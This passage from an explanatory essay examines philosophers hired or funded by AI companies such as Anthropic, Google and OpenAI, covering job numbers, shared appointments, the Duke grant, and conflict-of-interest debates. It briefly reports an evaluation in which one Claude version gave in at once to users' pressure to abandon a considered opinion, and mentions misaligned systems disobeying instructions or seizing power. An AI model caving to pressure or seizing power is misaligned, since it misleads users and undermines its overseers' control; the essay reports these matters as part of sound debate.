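The available numbers support Leiter's view. About 1,070 of the philosophy PhDs in Jennings's records were working outside academia. Not all 16 named people belong to that group, but if they did, they would make up 1.5 percent of it. Even if the true number at AI companies were five times as high, the share would be under 8 percent.

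Leiter's point about surplus PhDs is weaker than his point about numbers. A surplus lets a department fill a vacancy, but not necessarily with someone who knows the same subject. David Chalmers, the NYU philosopher of mind, thinks demand for philosophers with AI training exceeds supply, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. If he is right, a few departures could hurt the philosophy of AI without visibly affecting philosophy as a whole. Floridi's word would still be too strong, since at most three philosophers are known to have left permanent posts.

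A single senior departure can matter a good deal to a department. When Lederman accepted an offer from NYU in 2025, Leiter predicted that the loss would very likely push Texas out of the American top ten in philosophy. The rival employer in that case was another university, not an AI company.

Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta, is also doubtful about the reported boom in his guest essay on Daily Nous, *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*. The site introduced the essay with "AI companies are hiring philosophers! Sort of" and described the supposed new career path as more complicated and less clear than the press had made it seem.

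One commenter on Daily Nous, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wanted to work for an AI firm but found that most openings required hands-on programming. This is consistent with Chalmers's view that demand is high, if the demand is for the few philosophers who can also build or test AI systems. A new PhD who has only read about language models may find it as hard to get a job at an AI company as in a philosophy department.

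None of the twelve philosophers from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship is among the 16. So far, philosophers whom donors paid to move into AI safety have not usually taken their next job at an AI company.

### Lederman's two employers

A philosopher can work for a university and a company at once. Lederman, for example, who co-led the AI+Human Objectives Initiative in Texas, accepted a senior post at NYU starting in the 2026–27 academic year, according to Leiter Reports' *Lederman from Texas to NYU* (June 2025). By July 2026 he was on leave from Texas and had been teaching at NYU. He then announced that he was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" and would continue to teach.

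The announcement does not specify how NYU and Anthropic divide his time or pay. That division determines whether a department has money to hire another philosopher.

Suppose a senior professor costs a university $250,000 a year. If the professor stays full-time and works for a company one day a week, which many American universities allow, the department saves nothing. If the professor goes half-time, the department saves $125,000 a year, enough for a postdoc at $90,000 but not for a new assistant professor at $150,000 (the same costs as in the Texas example). If the professor takes unpaid leave, the department saves nearly the whole salary, but it can't safely promise a replacement a permanent job, because the professor may return.

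Appointments shared between a university and an AI company are more likely to create fixed-term jobs than permanent ones. They also let students keep a specialist teacher they would otherwise lose, and hear about alignment from someone who works on it at the company.

A professor normally spends part of the week on research that anyone can read. If an AI company pays for those hours instead, the university may get less research from them, because some of the results may remain confidential.

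### What the companies hire philosophers to do

The companies' jobs are closer to AI safety than most jobs that philosophy departments advertise, few of which mention AI safety. Sutherland told NPR that companies hire philosophers mainly to make models safer, and partly to improve how models reason. Lederman's job is in alignment, and Geoff Keeling works on AI welfare at Google.

Much of the work at Anthropic concerns Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its AI model to behave and why. Askell oversees the document. The first version took principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one, about 23,000 words long, owes more to Aristotle's virtue ethics. The company tries to give the model a good character so that it can handle situations that no rule anticipated. Sutherland instead sees the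 model's insistence on honesty as deontological, a fixed duty that it follows even when a lie might do more good. A document can contain both approaches, with firm rules for a few matters and judgment for the rest.

Google's philosophers work on a wider range of subjects, from political philosophy to animal cognition. Keeling also runs "moral imagination" workshops, where engineers turn an ethical concern into a product decision, such as what user research to do or how to build a feature.

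It is debatable whether a constitution does much to prevent a catastrophe, and Carlsmith raised the main objection himself when he took a job working on one. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions. On that view, a philosopher who improves the wording is working on the easier half of the problem, because writing "do not take over the world" is easier than building a system that reliably obeys it.

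Carlsmith took the job anyway, for several reasons. A system could cause a disaster by following its instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. The content of the instructions may affect how readily a system learns to obey them. How a system handles the many cases between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience could also affect whether it ever tries to seize power. He was not certain that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he expected to learn a lot there even if he later left.

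### OpenAI's grant to Duke

Company funding for university philosophers is harder to trace than company jobs. OpenAI's support for moral AI research at Duke University is the clearest example, but accounts of even that support conflict.

According to eWeek, OpenAI awarded $1 million for research on algorithms that predict people's moral judgments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, leads the project with Jana Schaich Borg of Duke's Social Science Research Institute. They have also written a book with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer on how AI could help people make better moral decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

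Heise's *Predicting moral decisions* describes the award as three years of funding for a professorship, ending in 2025. But Duke University's *Making Moral AI* classifies it as a research grant running from July 2022 to June 2026. The university's own record is the better evidence on both points. The dates may differ because Duke extended a three-year grant by a year so that the researchers could finish spending it.

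The money created no permanent post that is visible in these records. Sinnott-Armstrong was already a professor, and $1 million invested as an endowment would yield only $40,000 a year at the 4 percent rate used for Oxford. Spread over four years, the grant is $250,000 a year, enough for two postdocs at $90,000 each with some left for experiments. Duke does not list the people it paid.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded this line of research before OpenAI did. Its *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* records a grant of $205,147 to Duke from July 2018 to August 2020. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong had proposed using algorithms to help people avoid ignorance, confusion and partiality in their moral judgments. OpenAI thus paid established researchers to continue with a subject they had chosen before it supported them, much as Open Philanthropy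 did in Texas.

According to Heise, Sinnott-Armstrong told the news site TechCrunch that he was not allowed to talk about the work. The restriction can't have covered everything, because Schaich Borg has given a public presentation on the research. Her slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, list OpenAI as a funder, alongside the Templeton foundation and two sources at Duke. The restriction may have applied only to unfinished results or to the terms of the agreement.

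One grant cannot show how common such funding is. Duke's record gives the funder and the dates but no amount, and a search of university records for company money would often find no more than that. The advertisements for AI posts at Michigan, Ohio State, the LSE and Hong Kong list no AI company as a funder, so there is no sign that companies are paying for the growth in faculty jobs. Some contact between companies and academics does not involve a post. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

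A donor with business money can create permanent philosophy posts. *UnKoch my Philosophy Department* (Ciurria 2025) describes how the Charles Koch Foundation, whose money comes from the industrial group Koch Industries, gave $1.6 million to Bowling Green State University in Ohio in 2019. The grant supported a new program in philosophy, politics, economics and law and funded two tenure-track hires. At $150,000 a year each, two assistant professors would use up the grant in a little over five years, so the university presumably expected to pay them itself after that. OpenAI's grant to Duke was nearly two-thirds the size of the Koch grant.

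### Whether company money compromises philosophers

Alice Crary, of the New School for Social Research, thinks philosophers are already serving the industry's interests. She titled an April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. The Week summarizes a related charge of "ethics-washing" from WIRED, that hiring philosophers makes a company look serious about safety and makes its products look so advanced that serious people must think about them. The philosophers may have complete freedom in their research and still work for managers who answer to shareholders.

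Ciurria describes how funding might change what philosophers conclude. She compares philosophy with medicine, where studies have found that gifts from drug companies, even meals worth less than $20, affect what doctors prescribe. The doctors who receive the most gifts are also the most likely to believe that gifts do not influence them. She sees no reason to think philosophers are different. Her examples concern libertarian and conservative politics, but she extends the argument to other corporate sponsors.

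The comparison is limited because researchers can count prescriptions and check them against what patients needed, but there is no agreed measure of which philosophical conclusions are correct. Ciurria infers influence partly because some Koch-funded books suit the Kochs' interests. That could equally happen if the foundation picked authors who already held those views.

She accepts this but replies that it makes little difference, since a funder who backs only authors it agrees with still tilts the field. A simple example supports her. Suppose that 100 academic philosophers study AI, and 20 of them think companies should stop building more powerful models. All 100 spend two-fifths of the week on research, so those 20 do 20 percent of the research. A company then hires 15 of the other 80 to do research full-time. Nobody has changed their mind, but the 20 critics now do about 16 percent of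 the research.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the same dispute, concedes that philosophers with ties to the industry have a conflict of interest but denies that it is significant. Most work in AI ethics is critical of the technology, on subjects from mass surveillance to unemployment. Journals are more likely to publish an article that attacks AI than one that praises it, and grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem. The essay suggests that the usual pressures on philosophers, if anything, favor criticism.

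This is a fair description of academic philosophy, but it may not apply to philosophers employed by AI companies, who no longer need a journal's approval to keep their jobs. A field can also publish hundreds of papers on biased software while the philosophers closest to the companies avoid asking whether those companies should exist.

Carlsmith thinks that his employer, Anthropic, probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He names the pressures that might distort his judgment: a high salary, company shares, confidential information, colleagues who mostly agree with each other, and the public's tendency to read his job as an endorsement. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value.

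He also negotiated terms for his writing before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, including his work on the constitution. He may write freely on anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated. He would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

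These terms are fairly generous for a corporate job. They protect his essays on the risks of AI, which most of his readers know him for. But the company keeps control over the one subject on which he has inside knowledge, so he can give outsiders only an approved account of whether the constitution works. A tenured professor can publish a harsh assessment of it without permission, but will know much less about how the company uses it.

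Carlsmith has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, his employer. Just before he started there, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at the company, and that he might favor stronger regulation than it did. He did not yet have colleagues to offend or much to lose, so a similar statement after three years there would be more telling.

Comparing the same philosophers' work before and after they joined a company would provide better evidence than any of these arguments, because it would separate the effect of the job from the effect of selection. A change of view would not prove bias, since people may learn something inside a company that justifies the change. But money would be the more likely explanation if several philosophers became friendlier to their employer on questions that affect its profits, such as regulation, and did not change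 their views on questions that don't, such as the nature of belief. With perhaps a dozen people to study, the result would be suggestive at best.

Companies could supply other evidence by publishing the terms on which philosophers may speak, or by describing cases in which a philosopher's objection delayed or changed a product. Sutherland believes that philosophers hold fairly senior positions and are shaping how the models develop. That would count against the charge of ethics-washing, but he gave no example of an objection that cost a company money.

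Disclosing their funding would be a first step for university researchers. Ciurria observes that philosophers often do not name their funders and that the profession does not require them to. Readers know that Askell works for Anthropic and can take that into account, but they cannot do the same for a professor whose company grant appears only on a university web page.

### Eleos AI and other nonprofits

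Some philosophers want to work on AI full-time but not for AI companies. The philosophers Robert Long and Patrick Butlin work at Eleos AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies AI welfare. Long is its executive director, and Butlin works on AI consciousness and agency. Eleos accepts no money from AI companies so that it can criticize them, according to Humanists Australia. It recently advertised for research scientists at up to $429,000 a year, Meyer reports, nearly seven times the minimum salary of the Illinois postdoc. A nonprofit that pays this much can compete with the companies for staff, but it needs a great deal of donated money every year for each researcher.

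Eleos refuses company money but still depends on AI companies for access to their models, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Anthropic invited Eleos to evaluate the welfare of one version of Claude. Long's team interviewed the model and tested whether it would hold to a considered opinion. They insisted that Ringo Starr was the best Beatle and that any other answer was self-censorship. The model gave in at once, while a newer one held firm.

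Other nonprofits employ philosophers on more familiar safety questions. The RAND Corporation, a large American research organization, employs Beba Cibralic on AI governance and safety and Ben Boudreaux on AI and cybersecurity. Katja Grace, a former philosophy doctoral student, founded AI Impacts. The Future of Life Foundation has given at least one fellowship on AI issues to a philosophy graduate student, Paul de Font-Reaulx, which supports his work but does not provide a job when it ends.
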